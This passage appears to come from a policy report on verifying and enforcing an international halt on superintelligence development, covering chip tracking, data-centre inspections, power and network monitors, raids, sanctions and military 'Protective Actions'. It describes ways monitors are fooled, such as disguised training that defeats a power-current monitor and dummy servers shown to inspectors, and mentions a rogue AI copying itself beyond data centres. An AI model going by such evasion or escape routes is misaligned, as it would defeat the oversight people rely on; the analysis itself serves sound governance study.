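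Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has given its members the same right since 1997, though no member used it in the first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused state may respond with one of its own. States also have secrets unrelated to AI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, every additional check may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand more checks.

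### How long did secret nuclear sites last?

States have hidden nuclear facilities from a well-funded international inspectorate and several intelligence services. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe the monitoring system before the 1991 Gulf War as fairly robust, but note that it largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme. Inspectors concentrated on the sites and materials that states had declared. Iraq had been working on its programme for about nine years when it lost the war and had to admit inspectors with far wider powers.

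Other sites did not stay secret as long. Iran had been building its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz for about two years when an exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002. It had been working on a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, for about three years when the United States, Britain and France announced its existence in 2009. Syria worked on a reactor for about six years before Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the interior in 2007. American analysts had already noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was, because Syria had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof.

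That makes four discoveries in about 20 years of hiding, or roughly a 20 per cent chance of discovery per year. This estimate is crude. It leaves out any sites that nobody has found, so the true rate could be lower, but intelligence services knew about Fordow before they announced it, so the rate could also be higher. Governments can also mistakenly believe that a programme exists. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that they later found no longer existed.

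A data centre may be harder to identify than an enrichment plant, since it can pass for one of hundreds of legal data centres, whereas few states have any reason to enrich uranium. It may also need less time to do its work. Allison and Herzog note that nuclear detection has improved in bursts, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to broader inspection rights, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led investigators to combine trade, shipping and network data. Nuclear inspectors had the chance to learn from their failures, but enforcers might not get that chance if a covert AI project built a superintelligence.

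### Adding up the chances

Suppose that enforcers have five methods (sales records, customs and financial data, satellite and power monitoring, informers, and espionage), each with a 10 per cent chance per year of exposing a particular project. These numbers are illustrative, but not wildly unrealistic. Based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI guesses that investigators have detected about a quarter of all chip diversion, with a plausible range that starts at 10 per cent.

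Assume that each method has a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each year and that all the attempts are independent. Enforcers who relied on one method would have a 41 per cent chance of finding the project within five years (1 − 0.9^5). With five methods they would get 25 attempts, and their chance would rise to 93 per cent (1 − 0.9^25).

The chances of detection are unlikely to be independent from year to year or from method to method. A site inside a mountain is about as hard to photograph in the fifth year as in the first, and a security service that chooses its staff carefully will probably disguise its purchases carefully too. Suppose that three-quarters of projects are careless, so that each method has a 13 per cent chance per year of finding them, and that the rest are so well hidden that each method has only a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but 22 per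 cent of projects now survive for five years instead of 7 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the survivors are well hidden. Enforcers would have found nearly four projects in five, which would look like a good record, but they would have missed 78 per cent of the well-hidden ones.

In the extreme case, all five methods succeed or fail together each year, and the chance of discovery within five years drops back to 41 per cent. If the outcome is also the same every year, the chance stays at 10 per cent however long the enforcers wait. Adding a method that fails for different reasons would therefore help them more than improving one they already have. For example, a loyal staff may protect a project against informers, but its chips would still give off heat that enforcers could look for.

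Connections between methods can also help the enforcers. One odd electricity bill or one missing shipment would rarely prompt an inspection, but the two together probably would if they pointed to the same valley. When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments too.

### How large a project might slip through?

The AI Futures Project has made the most specific public estimate of what a state could hide. It gives an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI compute that China could have hidden by the time an agreement takes effect, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year earlier and does it competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in *Plan A*. The group's other estimate, that governments would fail to locate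 1.5 per cent of chips, is just above the pessimistic end of this interval.

A small share of the world's chips can still be a lot of hardware. *Plan A* puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval for diverted chips runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the median number would need nearly 1.3 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2 itself, though the chips of 2029 should need less. The estimate covers only the diversion of chips, and China would still have to power and cool them for years without being discovered. In the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

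A project like this would take more than a decade to become decisive, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of the group's calculations. The main reason is that the legal projects would have far more compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, some 200 times what the covert project has. The AI Futures Project gives the project a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The nuclear record leads to a similar figure, though perhaps by coincidence. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, 11 per cent of projects would stay hidden for ten years.

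Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing their analysis, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think further work could improve the analysis a lot. They expect better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without those tools, they still think a project of that size would very likely be discovered, but they are less sure.

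Critics have disputed the estimate of a decade more than the number of chips. One reader pointed out that, by some estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If so, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million minds, given algorithms as efficient as the brain's. The same reader asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. The AI Futures Project answers that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. This explains why *Plan A* holds back algorithms in particular, but a secret breakthrough is still possible, and the estimate of a decade holds only if there isn't one.

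Another critic, replying to the AI Futures Project, argued that China might find a covert project worthwhile even if it never won, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime. China would then be more likely to cheat than the low chance of success suggests. A third critic thought that two governments monitoring all the world's computing in real time would be at least as frightening as superintelligence.

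The estimate also does not apply to a stricter agreement. The AI Futures Project concluded that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give their owner little advantage under *Plan A*, might matter a great deal if governments dismantled the chip industry. The MIRI draft also stops legal projects from advancing, so a covert project would not have to advance faster than they do. Each hidden cluster that its enforcers missed would be more dangerous, so they would need to search more thoroughly.

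## How would known data centres and chip factories be kept under watch?

Once enforcers know where a cluster is, they can go in, count the chips and return the next day to check again. Most of these inspections would find nothing wrong.

Under the MIRI draft, an ordinary day at a declared data centre might begin with two inspectors, one American and one Chinese, reading the overnight alarms from the power sensors. A technician wants to replace a failed chip, so the inspectors check the serial numbers of the old chip and the new one. The old chip goes into a locked store, because it counts as a working chip until somebody destroys it under supervision. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a replacement rate from an American supercomputing centre; at that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need about nine such swaps a week. Later the inspectors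 read a university's application to train a medium-sized model and compare its code with a list of approved methods. They pick a few of yesterday's jobs for a rerun, to check that the operator described them truthfully. In the afternoon a truck arrives with servers that the owner announced two weeks earlier, and the inspectors watch the crew unload it.

The draft leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written, so the timetable is guesswork, but it provides for each of these tasks.

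### The rules at a declared site

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but they limit computation because inspectors can measure it before a training run starts. They set the threshold for the ban as low as 10^24 FLOP to leave some margin for algorithms that achieve more with the same computation.

Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show the coalition's technical body all the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must then approve the run in writing, so either country can stop it. The technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Similarly, American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are on site.

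A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can stop people from using large amounts of computation to improve them. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

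Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them at a declared site. A large data centre would stay where it is, under the same owner, and inspectors would visit. The owner of 40 chips in an office basement might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft gives governments 120 days to finish this, which is hard to reconcile with the two years its appendix allows for finding the smallest clusters. After that, each government would update its register of chips every 90 days.

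The limit covers chips that are in the same building, share a fast connection or work on the same computing job. Somebody who put eight chips in each of ten flats and trained one model on all of them would break the rule, though inspectors would have trouble noticing. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many, and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They accept that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight.

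### What each tool can establish

Inspectors can already count chips, but they have much less practice working out what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) review the options. The table combines their assessments with later work.

| Tool | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
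|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Which chips are present and whether they work | In use for export checks |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved equipment since the last visit | In use at nuclear sites |
| Power and current sensors | How hard chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Whether data leaving the site matches the declared work | Designs and early pilots |
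| Limits on links between chips | That groups of chips cannot easily train a model together | Possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Location checks on chips | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Prototype, with a commercial version in development |
| Other controls on chips | Which programs a chip runs, and the power to disable it remotely | Probably years from resisting a capable state |

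*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But two inspectors working 40-hour weeks would be there less than half the time, even if their shifts never overlapped.

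Cameras and seals would have to cover the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, it uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Data centres could use much of the same equipment, but AI has made video easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage, and placing them in view of one another so that one films anyone who tampers with another. They note that cameras of the IAEA's standard are not for sale.

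Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for an inspection by setting out dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run. Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy. If an owner had moved 1 per cent of the chips abroad, 300 such requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the moved chips.

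Working out what the chips are doing is harder. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates for the method. Kimpson published some that November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), after clamping a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like while the chip ran a small language model or sat idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

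At that rate, the 116,000 chips in the Grok 4 example would set off about 316,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, though, and a real training run would trigger thousands of sensors at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. A more serious weakness is that an operator could briefly run training while inspectors record the permitted work used to set the alarm level, then run one kind of disguised training for much longer without being detected. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings stopped the monitor from detecting that kind. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because it still detected more than 99 per cent of that.

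Network taps would let inspectors check an operator's account of the work its cluster does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It gives inspectors a short fingerprint of each piece of data, which they cannot use to reconstruct the data. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a false one. The taps would not prevent a secret training run inside the building, but they would make it hard to send the finished model out through the cables. Guards would also have to search people at the door, because a model's weights can fit on a portable drive.

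Inspectors would have less to interpret if the chips were physically unable to train a model together. Chips training a model together exchange corrections to billions of weights, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Cankaya and colleagues assume roughly that a group produces 100,000 tokens a second, each taking up about 200 bytes. A link just fast enough for that text would take almost 19 hours to send one uncompressed set of corrections for a model with 671 billion weights.

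Better methods of distributed training would weaken this limit. With the compression used in the Covenant-72B run, the 19 hours would shrink to about eight minutes. Most of the 200 bytes is packaging around the text, so removing it would allow a much slower link. But a group of 128 H100s could also train a model by itself, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about six months at the practical speed used earlier. Enforcers would need to make the groups smaller or find another way to watch each one.

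Controls inside the chips could replace many visits. The most advanced is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the reply must come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check does not work on chips in a crate, and a state that extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

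Nvidia is developing a fleet-monitoring service with location tracking, which it expects to offer first for its Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in an interview that Nvidia's own staff told him they could do the tracking. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. In December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip-export measures for the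 defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

More ambitious controls would report which programs a chip runs or let the coalition disable it remotely. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state, and another year or two to fit them to existing chips. A remote off-switch would be a deliberate backdoor, and China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors for the United States. Nvidia denies that they do. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree before using the switch, but China would also have to believe that no American engineer could use it alone.

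### Switching chips off

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. If the technical body cannot be sure what a cluster is doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch it off and inspectors to keep checking that it stays off.

A shutdown is much easier to verify, because a power meter only has to show whether the chips are running, not whether they are training a model or simulating the climate. A thousand H100s running in a hall that is supposed to be shut down would draw close to a megawatt. Inspectors could also seal the circuit breakers and point a camera at them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable even where every subtler method leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

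Shutdown would be expensive, though, for the owners and for everyone who relies on their services. Countries would also have less reason to join the agreement if they could not keep their chips running. Chips that have been shut down can also be switched back on. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart 100,000 H100s and reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, although repeating the Grok 4 run would take nearly four months. If the coalition had instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling, but they think tracking and monitoring would work well enough to make its cost hard to justify.

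### From the factory to the declared site

Any new chip that leaves a factory unrecorded adds to the hidden stock, so the enforcers would also have to watch production, which happens in only a few places. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins the two. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

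Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track processors and memory from the production line through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Before moving a server, its owner would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. For a shipment abroad, the two governments would agree on the route and on who had custody at each stage. Inspectors could watch the transfer, and the data centre would add the chips to its register on arrival. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

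Every chip factory throws away defective chips, so a dishonest one could cheat by reporting good chips as scrap. The draft makes this harder by treating defective chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Inspectors could also count memory stacks. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of them, so a shortfall in finished chips should leave unused stacks behind. If those were missing too, inspectors would know to look for both the chips and the memory.

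The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It allowed 13 years of inspections at designated plants that had made the missiles, including continuous monitoring at the gates. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the plant. Watching the gates was enough because a missile has to leave by truck, but a worker could carry several AI chips out in a rucksack, so inspectors at a chip factory would need to start counting the chips inside.

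Chip makers guard their methods closely and would dislike inspections. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that it already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories, but China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan would find Chinese inspectors in its most valuable factories much harder to accept than the IAEA's. American inspectors would need the same access to China's growing chip industry.

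The draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need approval from both the United States and China to sell the equipment, because a country that bought a factory's worth and then left the agreement could go on producing chips for years. Non-members would normally get neither. The two governments could also cap annual production to prevent anyone from building up a large surplus. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is currently infeasible to make frontier chips in secret because the factories are too large and complex to hide. They consider known sites and new chips much easier to control than chips that somebody has already hidden.

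### Inspectors now, or confidential tools first?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, think governments could skip most of the technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them, and have read-only access to messages, code, experiment logs and records of computer use, most of which the companies already keep. AI systems could search this material for signs of a violation, starting with the jobs that used the most computing power.

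Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. A sensor that measures electric current cannot distinguish a chatbot answering homework questions from one designing its successor, but an inspector who reads the logs might be able to.

The usual objection is that neither government would let its rival see so much. Critics argue that states will accept monitoring only if it protects their secrets, and that current tools for doing this cannot reliably stop a state from faking its workloads. An agreement would therefore have to wait for years of research. Baker and colleagues share some of this concern. They think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states will probably be able to get around the technical checks until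 research advances substantially.

Choussat and Khoja reply that secrets already leak when employees change jobs or publish their work, and that spies can bribe insiders or break into networks, so a country that refused inspection would lose many of its secrets anyway. This is a reasonable point about training methods, but inspection would make the losses faster and more complete. The extra losses would matter most under the kind of slowdown they propose, in which companies keep developing new methods, because a government with a covert project could send inspectors to learn those methods and pass them on. If governments halted frontier research, as the MIRI draft intends, inspectors would have fewer new discoveries to take home.

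Whole-lab inspection also covers only the companies that governments know about. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on satellite images, electricity data and audits of chip makers' records. They expect to be able to count the world's chips with confidence, which seems optimistic because Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China is so uncertain.

The two sides disagree more about when an agreement could begin than about the technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace tools that do not exist yet, and Choussat and Khoja would use inspectors while better tools are developed. Some of that development has started. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded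 team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results. Both firms build the tools and stand to gain if governments want them, but published failures would help anyone deciding how far to rely on them.

If the public and both governments were as convinced of the danger as the original question assumes, the governments could probably start by placing inspectors in commercial data centres. Military and intelligence sites would be harder. The MIRI draft would allow less physical access there and more automated monitoring, but automated monitoring is not ready. Until it is, each government would have to let foreign inspectors into these sites, switch off the chips there, or ask its rival to accept the uncertainty.

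## What happens once a violation is found?

Most alarms would have an innocent cause, such as a faulty sensor, a clerical error or a program the monitoring software doesn't recognize. Officials therefore need to corroborate an alarm before anyone raids a site, and somebody with the authority to act has to decide what to do. Afterwards, officials have to check that the project has stopped. Who does this work depends on where the chips are and whether the government there cooperates.

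| Step | Unlicensed cluster at home | Site in another member state | Site in a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Utility, chip dealer or informer | Intelligence agency or informer | Intelligence agency or informer |
| Corroboration | Police with a technical expert | International inspectors | A second, independent intelligence source |
| Decision | Judge | Host government, under pressure from the coalition | Heads of government |
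| Action | Police and electricians | Host's police, with inspectors watching | Customs and finance officials, then cyber units, then armed forces |
| Check | Inspectors count the chips | Inspectors count the chips and keep returning | Satellites and spies, or inspectors if they can get in |

Corroboration matters because violations should be rare. Suppose 10 sites out of 10,000 are breaking the rules, and a check flags 95 per cent of the guilty sites and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag nine or ten guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. A second check of the flagged sites, equally accurate but prone to different mistakes, would leave about nine guilty sites and one innocent one. But it would take time, and the two checks together would miss about one guilty site in ten.

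Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest sending in inspectors or going through a site's logs as second checks, which cost more but are more reliable. They also ask, without answering, who should be in the chain of command for shutting down AI training and how many false alarms a government should accept to avoid missing a real violation.

### A raid at home

Suppose somebody is running 1,000 H100s in a rented warehouse. The electricity company notices that the building is drawing nearly a megawatt, and the regulator finds no data centre registered at that address. At the practical speed used earlier, the cluster would take 23 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The police have time to get an ordinary warrant, but probably not to run a long undercover investigation.

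In the United States, the police would normally have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause to search the building. This would be much easier if the law made it an offence to keep an unregistered cluster, because the police would only need evidence that the chips were there, and could find out later what they were computing. A president could not create such an offence alone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that *Plan A* treats the United States as if the president could command it, when private companies own the data centres, Congress makes the laws and the courts settle property disputes. Congress would therefore need to pass the law well before any raid.

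Police would secure the building and its staff while an electrician cut the power, including any backup supply. That would stop the training run at once but also erase the chips' working memory, which might show what the run was doing. Investigators might prefer to copy the logs before the power is cut, unless they feared that the AI was dangerous or that someone was deleting evidence remotely. The drives would still hold saved copies of the weights.

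The police would then have to move the hardware. A thousand H100s fill 125 eight-chip servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms. Together they would weigh about 16 tonnes and fit on a few lorries. The chips would be worth about $31 million, so officers would need to guard the store and record every serial number. The serial numbers might also lead them to the dealer and to other customers. After the trial, the government could destroy the chips or move them to a declared site. Until it did so, it would be holding an unregistered cluster, so foreign inspectors would presumably want to count the chips as well.

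### A site on another government's soil

American police could not raid a data centre abroad, so if American intelligence found an undeclared site in another member state, the host government would have to close it. That government might not know about the site, or it might be protecting the owner.

Under the MIRI draft, the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

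Even if the Council decided immediately, the process could take six days. In that time, the 116,000 chips in the Grok 4 example could perform 3×10^25 operations, which is 30 times the draft's limit but 6 per cent of the Grok 4 run. The procedure could interrupt a long training run, but it would be too slow to stop a large site from exceeding the limit.

The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

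If inspectors confirmed the violation, the Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of the hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. Ideally the host would send its own police and engineers to shut the site down, and inspectors would seal the equipment. The host would need the legal power to enter, enough loyal officers, and a reason to do it. The coalition could make this easier by letting the data centre reopen as a declared site and sell permitted AI services, so the host would lose less money.

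### When a state refuses

A government that wanted the project to continue would not send its police to stop it. Outside emergencies, the MIRI draft calls for peaceful pressure on such a government first, including trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Customs officers, banks and diplomats would carry out these measures.

Sanctions could persuade a government to change its mind and could stop new chips from arriving, but they would do little to chips already running. At the replacement rate given earlier, a state that could buy no spares would lose only about half a per cent of its chips in a year.

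The next step would be sabotage, probably by intelligence agencies or military cyber units. They would need a good understanding of how the project worked and a way into its computers. Sabotage may kill nobody, and the attacker can deny it, but the operators could repair the damage and resume from a saved copy of the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on the threat of such attacks. The coalition could also seize shipments of chips on their way to the site, which would require warships or the help of countries along the route.

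As a last resort, armed forces could attack the site. They would need to know where it was and be confident about what was inside, and their political leaders would have to accept responsibility for the deaths and the possible retaliation. Satellites could then show whether the site was still giving off heat, but not how many chips were under the rubble or whether trucks had taken some away before the attack. Inspectors would have to enter the site to check, and a state that has just been bombed may not let them in.

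### Article XII: who may attack, and on what evidence?

The MIRI draft calls sabotage, seizure and military attack "Protective Actions" and regulates them in Article XII. Any member state may take them on its own, against a member or a non-member, if it has "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or is about to carry out, banned activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. Leaving seventeen H100s off a state's register would break the agreement but would not by itself justify an attack.

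The article does not define "credible", and the attacker does not need the Council's permission. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines for settling disputes will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Several rules are meant to prevent abuse. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the attack to take territory, change a regime or extract resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the banned activity has ended, somebody verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the attacker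 itself concludes that the threat is over. In return, other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

The Council reviews every action afterwards and can punish an unjustified one with the same measures it uses against other violations, including sanctions. This is a weak safeguard against the United States and China, the two strongest members, because each would sit on the Council when it judged their own attack. It might still deter a smaller state from using the article as an excuse to bomb a neighbour.

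A state that left the agreement could still face Protective Actions. It would also have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A switch might stop a defiant state without an attack, but both countries would have to install it while they were still cooperating.

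Most arms-control agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written limits may prevent misuse.

### What force cannot undo

A raid can seize chips and an airstrike can destroy them, but someone may already have copied the model's weights. A one-terabyte copy takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre's connection. A host with 24 hours' notice of an inspection could send a copy abroad, and searching people and vehicles at the gate would not stop the transfer.

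Suppose enforcers shut down the training run in the Grok 4 example on day 80 of 100, and the staff lost their chips. If the staff still had the latest saved copy of the weights, they would need only another 20 days on similar hardware to finish.

Destroying the drives would not prove that every copy of the model is gone. Tamper-proof logs would help, but Barnett points out that a developer might still extract the weights through side channels, which are physical signals, such as a chip's power use, that leak information about what it is processing. This would be much easier for a developer than for an outside thief. Barnett therefore recommends that once anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out. This could still fail if a copy had left before the monitoring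 began, so enforcers would have to keep treating the model as if it existed, even after confirming that a site was shut down.

An AI that could copy itself to other computers would be harder still to stop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a rogue AI that is confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. They list options for further research, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett notes that even high-altitude pulses might not be enough, because some data centres have shielding.

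The staff would also remember how to build the system. A government could prosecute its own citizens, but offering them other work might be more effective. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave Soviet weapons scientists other work so they would have less reason to sell their skills. Under the MIRI draft, officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics and keep track of where they were employed. The coalition could not interview or track researchers in a state that had refused to cooperate, and the team could start again as soon as it found more chips.

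### Nuclear escalation, mistakes and the law

The most serious objection to using force is that the target might have nuclear weapons. It could mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a war, especially if the site was on a military base. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and low under a coordinated halt.

Barnett also addresses doubts about whether leaders would carry out their threats. He thinks leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban on others. This seems plausible, but it covers only the attacker's resolve. The attacked state presumably does not share the fear, or it would have stopped, and it may respond as it would to any other bombing. Against a nuclear power, the coalition would probably have to rely on sabotage and on denying it chips,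 and it might decide that neither was worth the risk.

The worst result of a false alarm would be an attack on an innocent site. In the earlier example, one site in ten was still innocent after two checks. That error rate might be acceptable for an inspection, but it is far too high for bombing. Article XII's public statement and later review would expose a mistake only after people had died. The gentler steps protect an innocent state better because it could clear itself by letting inspectors in. But it might refuse if the building held unrelated military secrets, so a refusal should count as evidence, not proof.

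The legal case for force is also doubtful. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which Article XII cites, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to come early because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could develop fast. Many lawyers accept a right to stop an attack that is about to happen, but a training run may be months or years from harming anyone. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which Israel had claimed was self-defence.

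Treaty members could promise one another not to retaliate, but the treaty would not bind other states, and the UN Charter would override it wherever the two conflict. The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorising it. Even if the United States and China agreed not to use their vetoes, Britain, France or Russia could still block the resolution.

### How long is there to respond?

A state that will not attack a rival for violating an agreement can still respond by ending its own compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which chips show whether each state is complying but do not force it to comply. If one state cheats, the others are likely to stop complying too. This response works only if they discover the cheating before the cheater has gained a decisive advantage.

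*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the response window, the time available to respond, changes during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that freeze AI development for 36 months while the leader is six months ahead. The follower then secretly resumes. The window starts when it does, so detecting the project uses up part of the window.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is that monthly share and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With δ at 13.2 per cent and u at 3.9, a six-month gap takes 12 months to close. In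 the full model, where research speeds up over time, Gan sets δ at 10.6 per cent to get the same 12 months.

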